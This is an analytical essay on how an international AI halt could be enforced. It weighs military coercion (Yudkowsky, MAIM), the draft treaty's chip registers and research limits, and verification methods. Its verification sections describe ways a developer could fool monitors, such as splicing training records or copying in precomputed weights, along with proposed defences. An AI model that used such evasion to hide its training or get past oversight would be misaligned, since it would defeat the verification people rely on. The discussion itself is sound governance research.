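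The third objection concerns precedent. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another's territory, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with Security Council authorisation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, credits the ban with making wars of conquest exceedingly rare and warns that this may be ending. A government that bombed a data center because of what a future model might do would weaken the rule further. Another government could use the same reasoning to justify attacking a neighbour's virology laboratory.

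Yudkowsky cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He thought that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* thought Israel had been right to attack, but pointed out that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. The commenter knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that has not attacked a member first. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, and historians still disagree about whether it delayed Iraq's weapons programme or led Iraq to continue it in secret.

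Osirak is also an odd precedent for enforcing a treaty because Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel, which bombed the reactor, did not. Syria was a member too when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007, and so was Iran when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Membership did not protect these states, none of which had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Nobody attacked North Korea after it tested a bomb. Enforcing an AI treaty in the same way would mean attacking weak countries, including members, but not strong ones.

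### Law, threats and force

Yudkowsky's general defence is that all politics depends on force. A person who defies a law may go to jail, and one who tries to escape may be shot. An effective treaty may likewise require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He wanted advocates to be honest about this, and thought it unfair that critics called him violent for saying what every supporter of law already accepts.

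Yudkowsky is right about domestic law, but the comparison with treaties is loose. A citizen who breaks a law can usually appeal to a court and vote against the people who wrote it. Most treaties between states last because each side expects that if it cheats, the other will stop complying or impose economic penalties such as tariffs. Countries do not respond to a broken trade agreement with military force. The defence therefore works best for force against members who break their promises. Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force weakens his case for force against an outsider, because a strike that the Security Council had not authorised would ordinarily be unlawful. He added that lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force can be right. This is true, but a government that relies on it can no longer say that it is merely enforcing the law.

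Others defend the proposal by saying that a credible threat is meant never to be carried out. If the great powers agreed on a ban, a small country would probably give in to diplomacy or sanctions without an airstrike. But the UN Charter forbids threats as well as attacks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes in its discussion of nuclear-armed states. A threat is also believable only if the government making it has prepared to act. Yudkowsky doesn't use this defence. He wrote that threatening such things and then not having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them.

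His threat is more believable than an ordinary ultimatum because the allies would have a reason to carry it out even after it had failed. Carrying out most threats gains the threatener nothing once the other side has held out, but a strike on a data center would remove the thing the allies fear. They are therefore less likely to be bluffing, but also more likely to attack if the other side does not yield.

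### The 2025 book on a state that refuses

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025) quotes the central passage, a scenario in which the United States, Britain, China and Russia have all begun taking the danger seriously. "A different nuclear power" thinks the danger is childish nonsense and starts building a data center to advance AI.

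Yudkowsky and Soares would have the other powers explain that the data center frightens them and ask the country not to build it. If the country carries on, the other powers must make clear that they will have to destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike. A threat of nuclear retaliation should not stop them, because "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". They should also offer to let the country join the treaty on equal terms, with its chips monitored like everyone else's.

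The book adds a request, a warning, less violent means and a fair offer to the article's proposal, but it keeps the same underlying commitment and applies it directly to a nuclear power. Four nuclear powers are already in the coalition, so the one that refuses must be France, India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, any of which could kill millions of people in response.

The passage also states that the warning is "not a threat to force compliance", because the allies are acting out of terror for their own lives. This may accurately describe their motive, which would matter to a government deciding whether the demand was a pretext for something else. But the government must still either accept monitoring or lose the data center, and forcing that choice is coercion in any ordinary sense of the word, even when done in self-defense.

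Mowshowitz is more sympathetic than most reviewers but does not endorse the ban. He wants governments to build the capacity for such a treaty now in case they need it later. He describes the plan as a treaty "enforced the way any other treaty would be enforced". Yudkowsky's 2023 concession is more accurate, because hardly any treaties include a threat to bomb countries that haven't signed them.

### Deterrence by sabotage, without a treaty

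Coercion also appears in plans by people who reject a moratorium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage their rivals' most dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking one another.

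Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the result. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it might let the state dominate every other country. Rivals will therefore act before the project finishes, and since each state can expect this, none will try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, and that it requires only a shared understanding of the situation, without lengthy treaty negotiations.

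The threats rise in steps:

1. Espionage against developers, their devices and their buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centers or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

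Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks to be unnecessary in practice, but the possibility of such attacks explains why a state could not simply defend its project. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. To limit the damage, they would place data centers far from cities, have states explain their escalation steps to one another, and use the threat of sabotage as leverage to obtain inspections. They also recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centers, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, so the regime might end up including a fair number of agreements.

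"Superintelligence Strategy" dismisses a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the dangerous abilities it would forbid, and because nobody could verify it. The paper argues that countries will break their treaties "without the threat of force". Yudkowsky agrees almost completely on this point, but the two proposals differ on who may be attacked and who decides. Under Yudkowsky's, the allied countries would give up large training runs themselves and then enforce an agreed limit on outsiders. Under the paper's proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states carry on developing AI, and any rival may disable a project that it believes to be an unacceptable risk. There is no agreed threshold, and a state does not have to wait for an inspector or council to make a finding. When Vice described Yudkowsky's proposal, it imagined the United States and China striking each other's data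 centers, a scene that fits MAIM much better.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* urges policymakers to "put this strategy into action". It summarises the deterrent as a threat of "preventive sabotage" and does not mention missiles. Sabotage is better than an airstrike, but it may not remain available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would slow both sides down, which it considers a benefit. It also warns that projects could become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, which would leave states with nothing to threaten except missiles and create "a dangerously unstable situation".

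Governments considered preventive attacks on dangerous technology long before anyone proposed an AI pause. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Data centers are already military targets for reasons that don't involve an AI treaty. On 2 March 2026 Iranian drones hit an American company's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) describes damage to buildings, power failures and interruptions to banking.

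Coercion is therefore not unique to pause proposals, and a fair assessment would compare the violence a treaty might cause with the violence of an unrestrained race. A treaty could reduce the total, since inspectors can settle suspicions that spies would leave open. But a worldwide ban creates a risk that deterrence between rivals mostly avoids, because for as long as it lasted it would have to cover countries with no ambition to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues can leave most of the world's data centers alone because they worry mainly about bids for superintelligence, although they too would deny chips to terrorists and "small pariah states".

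Not every halt needs threats of military force. Two governments could try a one-year pause on the understanding that each would resume if the other did. Force becomes hard to avoid when a halt must last for decades, cover the whole world and allow no exceptions.

### A neutral state builds a large cluster

A rich, peaceful country with no nuclear weapons might stay out of a treaty that the United States, China and most other states have joined. It might then announce plans for a civilian cluster of 100,000 H100s to train a model for its hospitals and universities, hiding nothing but refusing to accept inspectors or a limit on training. Its scientists might sincerely believe that the project is safe.

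The country would first have to get the chips, which would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. If the members had agreed on export controls early enough, the project would probably end there, without force. A government alarmed enough to consider war should be willing to stop exports first. It could also offer the country cheap access to existing medical models, which would meet much of the stated need.

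If the country bought its chips before the treaty began, the members would have as long as construction took to negotiate, perhaps a year or two, but little time afterwards under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Running at about 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would pass that ceiling in about seven hours, although they would need nearly five months to match the training compute of Grok 4. With a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the members would have more than nine months to negotiate after the machines were switched on. A low ceiling therefore makes it far more likely that they would have to act against an unfinished building.

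Treaty members could impose sanctions on a country building a banned cluster, but sanctions work slowly, and a proud government might finish the cluster sooner in defiance. Sabotage could buy time, but it would violate the country's sovereignty, and if it were discovered, other states might see the treaty as a threat to them too. An airstrike would destroy the chips and could kill workers there. It would have to happen before training ended and anyone could copy the weights, so the members would have to attack before they could test whether the finished model was dangerous.

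The legality of a strike would depend on the Security Council, which could declare the cluster a threat to peace and authorise force if no permanent member vetoed it. An authorised strike would still be coercion without consent, but the country accepted the Council's powers when it joined the United Nations. If a permanent member used its veto, a strike would lack that authority, and the treaty's members would be asking everyone to trust their judgement of a danger that the target country denied.

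How far treaty members should go depends on how dangerous they think a single cluster is. If they believe it would add only a little to a risk that many other projects share, they can tolerate it while pressing for inspections, much as the world tolerates Pakistan's nuclear weapons. But if they believe it could kill everyone, they can't accept it, and a threat of force will back their sanctions and offers, whether stated or not. A government would need very good evidence to act on that belief against a peaceful country, and much of that evidence would have to persuade states with no stake in the treaty.

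If the neutral country had fifty nuclear warheads, export controls and the offer of medical models would work as before. But an airstrike might lead to millions of deaths, and the threat of one would be much less credible. Yudkowsky and Soares would still favor a strike. Most governments would probably try sabotage and then tolerate the cluster.

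## How much monitoring a halt would need

Governments have to know that a forbidden cluster exists before they can put pressure on a country over it. Critics say that finding out would take a police state. Whether they are right depends on whom inspectors would have to watch. As long as breaking the rule takes a large data center, governments need only targeted inspection, in which officials monitor only a short list of sites, firms or chips. Once a home computer is enough, governments need mass surveillance, which means monitoring a whole population without suspecting anyone in particular. A halt could start with targeted inspection and end up needing mass surveillance, and the serious disagreement is about how fast that would happen.

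### Mass surveillance and the vulnerable world

The fullest description of mass surveillance as a defence against technology comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Ordinary laws would not have saved the world's cities in that history, because some people want to destroy a city and don't care whether they get caught.

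A government facing that danger would have to stop every attempt in advance. Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, governments could watch everyone on Earth for less than 1 percent of the world's economic output.

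Bostrom claims that if technology keeps advancing, it may reach a point where civilisation would very probably be devastated without much stronger policing, much stronger global governance, or both. He leaves open whether such a point exists, but thinks nobody should be confident that it doesn't. He also argues that governments may have to build the monitoring system early, because building it would take years and the danger might arrive within days.

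Bostrom did not recommend building the surveillance system. He describes his case as "pro tanto", meaning that it counts in favour of surveillance but other reasons may outweigh it, and he gives no verdict on the balance. He also lists reasons against the system. Despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never lose power. He writes that even a system that governments built but left switched off would carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". A reader complained that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against the surveillance argument, treated Bostrom's thought experiment as a plan, and its author conceded that some of the wording was sloppy.

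The most useful passage for AI is a footnote in which Bostrom separates dangers that almost anyone could unleash from dangers that arise because a few powerful actors have bad incentives. He puts a race to build superintelligence in the second group, because the leading developer might launch an unsafe system for fear that a more reckless rival would launch one first. Bostrom doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help much with this second kind of danger. It might even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. He suggests effective global governance, with inspections as intrusive as the danger requires.

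So Bostrom's paper offers little support to critics of a halt as long as only a large company or a state can build dangerous AI. If a hobbyist could build it, AI would pose the same problem as the paper's homemade atomic bombs, and the "freedom tags", the paper's wearable surveillance devices, would become relevant.

### What the draft treaty would monitor

The draft treaty of November 2025 is a good test of how far targeted inspection can go, because Scher and colleagues wrote out its rules in fifteen articles and set very low limits on training, which determine most of the other rules. A developer who wanted to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to show officials all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present in person, would then each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and officials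 could examine the model during training and order a pause.

A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that already exist, many of which took more than 10²⁴ to train. Training that uses less than 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Sixteen H100s would reach that figure in about a week, but a fast gaming card, sustaining perhaps 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, would need more than five years, so the training limits would not constrain a student with a desktop computer.

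The rules on chips would apply to any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to register all such clusters in its territory and place them in declared facilities. The register would list the chips' locations, types, connections to one another and, where possible, serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require approval and two weeks' notice, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property. Large data centers could generally stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

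The drafters estimate that sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations, which is 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. This assumes that the chips use fast, low-precision arithmetic and run at half their top speed. With the more precise arithmetic that the H100 rating refers to, at 40 percent of top speed, they would take five years. An unregistered cluster of this size could therefore exceed the cap, but only by running for years.

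The same arithmetic governs how quickly the authorities would have to find clusters of different sizes. Scher and colleagues give this timetable, with the faster assumption throughout:

| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities register it by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
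| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For most cluster sizes, officials would aim to find a cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. The two years given for the smallest clusters are hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty's text. The drafters expect to find sites with 10,000 chips easily, because satellites can see the buildings and power lines. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. To find these, police would go through sales records, interview technicians, monitor repair shops and smugglers, and pose as buyers or sellers. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100.

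This is about as intrusive as policing other contraband. It could be unpleasant for people in the chip trade, including some who had done nothing wrong. But very few private individuals own more than sixteen H100s.

Inspectors would continuously monitor the registered sites, using tamper-proof cameras and measuring power use and network traffic. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes physical visits, which could start at once, from checks built into the chips, which raise separate questions about privacy. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, and few people regard meat inspection as a step towards authoritarian rule.

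Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. The draft allows up to twenty surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council that runs the treaty would have to approve each one unanimously, and its initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. To make up for this, Scher and colleagues rely on both countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. The possibility of a secret state project is a reason to worry that the treaty would fail, but spying on a foreign army's data centers is not mass surveillance.

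When a member suspected another of cheating, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then order closer monitoring, require the government to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could decide on its own judgement to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, as long as it published its reasons. The council would review the attack afterwards. Members would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said it was for. False alarms would be very dangerous with penalties like these, so even a government that disliked inspectors might prefer them to leaving rivals to guess what it was doing.

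### How falling compute widens the circle

This monitoring works only while forbidden training takes a great many chips. The critics' strongest point is that the number needed keeps falling as training methods improve.

If training an AI model to have a certain ability takes 10²⁵ operations today, and that number falls threefold every year, then in ten years it will have fallen by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1.7 × 10²⁰. A gaming card sustaining 6 × 10¹³ operations a second could do that many in 2.8 million seconds, or about a month. Inspectors who had started with a few hundred buildings would then have to consider millions of homes.

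A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed is a cautious estimate, which Scher and colleagues take from research published in 2024. It is also the bottom of the range that Peter Barnett gave in 2026. If the fall were tenfold a year, it would take slightly under five years before one gaming card could produce the same ability in a month of training. At sixtyfold, the top of Barnett's range, it would take less than three. Progress at that rate would have to slow eventually, since after ten years it would imply training a large language model with fewer operations than a phone performs in a thousandth of a second. But people learn from far less data than today's models need, which suggests to the drafters that much more efficient methods exist.

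The cap on unregistered chips would need to be lowered much sooner. To give the same protection, it would have to fall as fast as the compute needed, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. After about five years, it would be down to a single gaming card. A single discovery could also require several years' worth of reductions at once. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

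There are some good replies, though none removes the problem. One is that 10²⁵ is the wrong starting point because developers passed it long ago, and a government would gain nothing by searching homes for an ability that anyone can download. The argument matters for abilities that no released model has. Suppose those abilities first require 10²⁸ operations of training, well above any known run. If the computation needed then falls threefold each year, one gaming card could do the work in a month after about sixteen years instead of ten, so a starting point a thousand times higher adds only about six years.

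The savings may also be smaller on small computers, because companies look for methods that work in very large training runs. A technique that saves nine-tenths of the compute in a data center may save far less on one card. If so, home computers would lag behind these figures, perhaps by years.

The best reply, which also applies to Hanson's argument, is that a halt would itself slow the fall in the compute needed. If the requirement started at 10²⁵ operations and fell only 1.5-fold a year, it would still be 1.7 × 10²³ after ten years, and the gaming card would need about ninety years to perform them. The card could not finish the run in a month until the twenty-seventh year. The 1.5 figure is only an illustration, because nobody has observed a halt, but it shows that the rate of improvement matters far more than where the cap starts.

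However, a cap on chips might not slow research much. People could still test ideas on small models, and developers who can't buy more compute have a stronger motive to use what they have efficiently. This is why the draft treaty also restricts research.

### Why limits on research are more intrusive

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but say they see no other way to make the halt last. Their draft would restrict work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on spreading a training run across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI in general. Officials would decide which restricted research could continue under observation and which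 would be banned. Members could not allow anyone to fund, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

To enforce this, each country would have an agency keep in contact with researchers whose work comes close to restricted topics and punish those who break the restrictions. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the researcher's own government could observe. They could also track where those people were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A footnote suggests governments might explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

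At first this could still be fairly well targeted. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and say many in the field think only a few hundred of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. But millions, possibly tens of millions, know the basics, and the drafters concede that a handful of people could pursue a new approach to AI on ordinary hardware. A ban meant to catch them would have to reach well beyond the leading companies.

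Limits on research restrict liberty more than limits on chips do, even when they affect fewer people, perhaps only a few thousand. An inspector can count chips, which often have serial numbers, without learning anything about their owner's opinions. To find out whether somebody is doing forbidden research, an official has to read drafts, ask about conversations and check what the person teaches, which is surveillance of thought and speech.

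Monitoring would also be harder for researchers to escape than for companies, which can avoid inspections by selling their chips. A researcher can't give up what she knows, and because the draft covers people who worked on restricted topics in the past, the interviews could continue for the rest of her career.

The boundary is also vague. It is harder to tell whether a new method would "significantly increase" what a general model can do than whether a building holds more than sixteen H100s. A student who finds a cheaper way to train a speech recogniser may have found a cheaper way to train everything else. In an emergency, the treaty's director could redraw the boundary immediately, and the change could stand for thirty days before the council had to agree. Sensible people would avoid work near the boundary, so the rule would probably stop a good deal of harmless work. Its effect would depend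 heavily on how far free-speech law protects papers and code, at least in countries with such a law.

The drafters answer that democracies have done similar things before. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. Until 1996 the United States also used its arms-export rules to restrict encryption. Both cases show that a country can limit research without becoming authoritarian. Encryption is the closer but less reassuring comparison, because it is a general tool that banks, shops and private citizens all need. Machine learning is also widely used, including by a great many scientists, whereas most physicists never need to work on bomb design.

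Advocates of a long halt can argue that these limits on research could make mass surveillance unnecessary. Governments would monitor some thousands of researchers now to avoid ever having to monitor millions of home computers. This might well be a good trade if it worked. But someone could reveal a better training method to the whole world in one anonymous post, and no agency could recall it. Governments would then have restricted research and still have to worry about home computers.

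Governments might also want to watch the people who use AI. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, officials would need more invasive controls on what people do with finished models, in addition to controls on training. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter. That judgement has dated quickly, because AI now does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. A halt that began today might therefore have to include checks on what customers ask models to do.

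AI companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, and software could look for forbidden AI research in much the same way. At a government's request, companies would be scanning the conversations of an enormous number of people suspected of nothing, and they would miss anyone running a downloaded model at home. This possibility comes closer to what critics fear than anything else in the draft, and it becomes more likely the longer governments wait to begin a halt.

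### The drafters' admission of authoritarian risk

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse three parts of the treaty: the concentration of AI chips in known places, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. Most of their defence compares this risk with the power that a superintelligence would give whoever controlled it, which is a separate question. They discuss safeguards only briefly, saying that control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency would reduce the risk.

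Under multinational control, the United States and China could each veto the treaty's officials, so neither could easily turn the inspectorate against the other. But the veto would not protect a citizen whose own government misused the rules, and none of the treaty's fifteen articles gives a researcher an appeal to an independent court. National agencies would impose the penalties, so a scientist in Shenzhen would have much less recourse than one in California, who could turn to American judges. The treaty would also give a government that already persecutes dissidents a respectable reason to keep files on some of its best-educated people.

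Drafters could fix some of this fairly easily by requiring a judge's approval before a compulsory interview, setting a date on which the research limits expire unless governments renew them, and forbidding officials to use the files for anything but enforcing the treaty. These rules would matter a lot in countries whose courts can enforce them and very little elsewhere. The treaty would not make a democracy authoritarian by the definition political scientists use, but it could help an authoritarian state monitor and control its people somewhat more effectively.

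### Lighter tracking

Some proposals would require less monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that data centers report how they are used and that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. A country without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Most of the pressure would fall on governments and chip sellers. The plan requires less monitoring partly because it would not halt frontier training, which the United States and its allies would continue in a joint project.

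A closer comparison is Plan A, part of the AI 2040 roadmap from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited "whitesites" and make their work visible to each other. Development would speed up in the early 2030s and pause in the middle of the decade, once models matched human geniuses. Researchers would work on alignment during the pause, and companies would then deploy millions of these models.

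Accepting a shortfall of 1.5 percent would spare the police much of the search for small clusters, the part of the draft treaty that would intrude most on private owners. Of every ten million chips, 150,000 would be unaccounted for, and the risk would depend on where they were. They would be fairly harmless if scattered among hobbyists and small firms, but enough for a frontier training run if they were all in one building. A building that size would be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues object to reasoning in percentages because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world's stock of chips doubled, a 1.5 percent shortfall would leave twice as many unmonitored.

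Plan A also depends on an assumption, reported in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, that ten years will pass before anyone can assemble computing power that nobody can track. If those years began in 2026, they would end in the mid-2030s, just as the pause was due to begin. Genius-level models would already exist by then, so Plan A's members would have to guard the models' weights against theft and monitor how people used the models. The draft treaty's low cap on training is meant to keep governments out of that position. Plan A would be easier on chip owners in its first years, but by the pause it might require considerably more monitoring of the people who use AI.

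## Verification methods designed to protect privacy

Checking what chips are doing is harder than counting them. A frontier data center may hold a company's model weights and training code, millions of customers' conversations and sometimes military work. Its owner will not want inspectors to see any of this, especially inspectors from a rival country. Since 2023 researchers have designed ways for an owner to prove that a data center obeyed a rule without revealing what is inside. These designs should protect company and state secrets fairly well if engineers can make them secure. Private citizens would gain less, because their privacy depends mainly on how many people a rule covers and who keeps the records.

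### Shavit's scheme

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme that many later designs build on. He wanted to assure governments that nobody was using large numbers of specialised chips for a forbidden training run, without restricting consumer computers or exposing anyone's models and data. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of how the training produced those weights. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips.

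Training changes the weights step by step, so an inspector who starts from one snapshot of the weights and repeats the declared training should get a result that closely matches the next snapshot. The inspector needs to repeat only a small, randomly chosen part of the run. A developer who had faked a tenth of the record would go undetected about 35 percent of the time after ten checks, and about 0.5 percent of the time after fifty.

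A developer could cheat by joining the records of two training runs, which leaves a fault only at the join, or by writing "training" code that merely copies in weights computed earlier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors could check the structure of the code, test whether each snapshot of the model has best memorised the data it was just trained on, and require the developer to use the data in a random order. Researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments and cannot rule out attacks they haven't thought of.

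### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute RAND, divide verification into four questions: whether a data center's owner truthfully described the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the data center also did undeclared work, and whether the owner has other, secret data centers. A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors check least well, so the weakest check largely determines how well the whole system works.

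They propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. The layers are meant for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, not for smaller users. The table combines their assessments with estimates of building time from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

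| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The code, data and models that the chips used | Weak versions exist | At least two years for better designs; about $120 billion to replace 4 million chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | No complete method for interpreting the traffic | Perhaps several months for simple devices; two to three years for a secure processor beside each chip |
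| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Unsolved technical problems | Up to one sensor per chip, so possibly millions |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation an employee knows about | Close to ready | Relatively cheap and quick |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other or the declaration | Close to ready | Relatively cheap and quick |
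| National intelligence | Secret sites and hidden work | In use for other treaties | Uses existing agencies |

Security features inside chips would give inspectors the clearest view, but they have a poor record. Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits of a finished chip, so fixing one could require replacing chips at high cost.

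Separate devices avoid some of these problems, but they have to infer from outside what a chip is doing. Power use is a rough guide, since a chip may be doing anything from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of the useful work it is capable of. By contrast, a single network tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to discard most of the data and keep random samples.

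The last three layers depend on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, and a government would find it hard to keep that many people quiet. But it could choose a small, loyal team for a secret project, and as AI does more of the research, the team can be smaller.

In a similar judgement about the whole field, Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computing as impossible to verify today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. A government that wanted a halt next year would therefore have to rely mostly on people and physical inspections.

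### Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs

Confidential computing is a chip feature that lets two parties who distrust each other run a program on their combined data. They agree on the program, and each encrypts its data so that only that program, running on that hardware, can read it. The chip then runs the program and signs the answer. An inspector could use this to test a company's model without seeing the weights or showing the company the test. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

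Both parties have to trust the chip, but a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust one designed in California, and an American inspector has just as little reason to trust one designed by Huawei. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could therefore only take samples apart and hope that the rest were the same.

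Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than trust in the chip. The owner of a model produces a short proof that a calculation on hidden data gave a certain result. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, that each step of training followed the declared method, or that the training as a whole had some property.

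The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that the fastest system of its day needed just under 25 seconds to prove a calculation by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million weights. That was at least 185 times faster than earlier systems, but a modern chip can do the calculation itself in a few thousandths of a second, so the proof still took thousands of times longer. Training is harder to prove because, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains, the proof must also cover the corrections to the weights and the random choice of data. If proving a three-month training run took a thousand times as much computing as the run, the same data center would need 250 years to produce the proof.

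The resources needed to prove how a model was trained are falling. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates them for models with up to 13 billion weights by measuring the individual operations and adding up the results. Fewer resources are needed to prove that a finished model reaches a claimed score on questions an auditor has chosen, and the amount doesn't depend on how long the training took. But this kind of proof can't verify a halt, since a model can reach the score after far more training than the rules allow. Even a perfect proof about a declared training run can't show that the owner didn't carry out another one, so inspectors still have to monitor the chips.

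### Methods that need little or no new hardware

Some checks, such as the draft treaty's chip registers and cameras, could begin soon if governments let inspectors in. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate that setting up a register would take less than a year. Inspectors could also repeat parts of the declared work, as in Shavit's scheme. They would need a data center that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

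One promising proposal is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must repeatedly exchange corrections to its weights, which can amount to around a terabyte each time. Answering a customer requires sending only a little text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and a slow connection out of it. A connection that carried one megabyte a second could deliver well over 100,000 words every second, but would take more than eleven days to send a terabyte. Inspectors would have to check the cables, but would not need to read the data passing through them.

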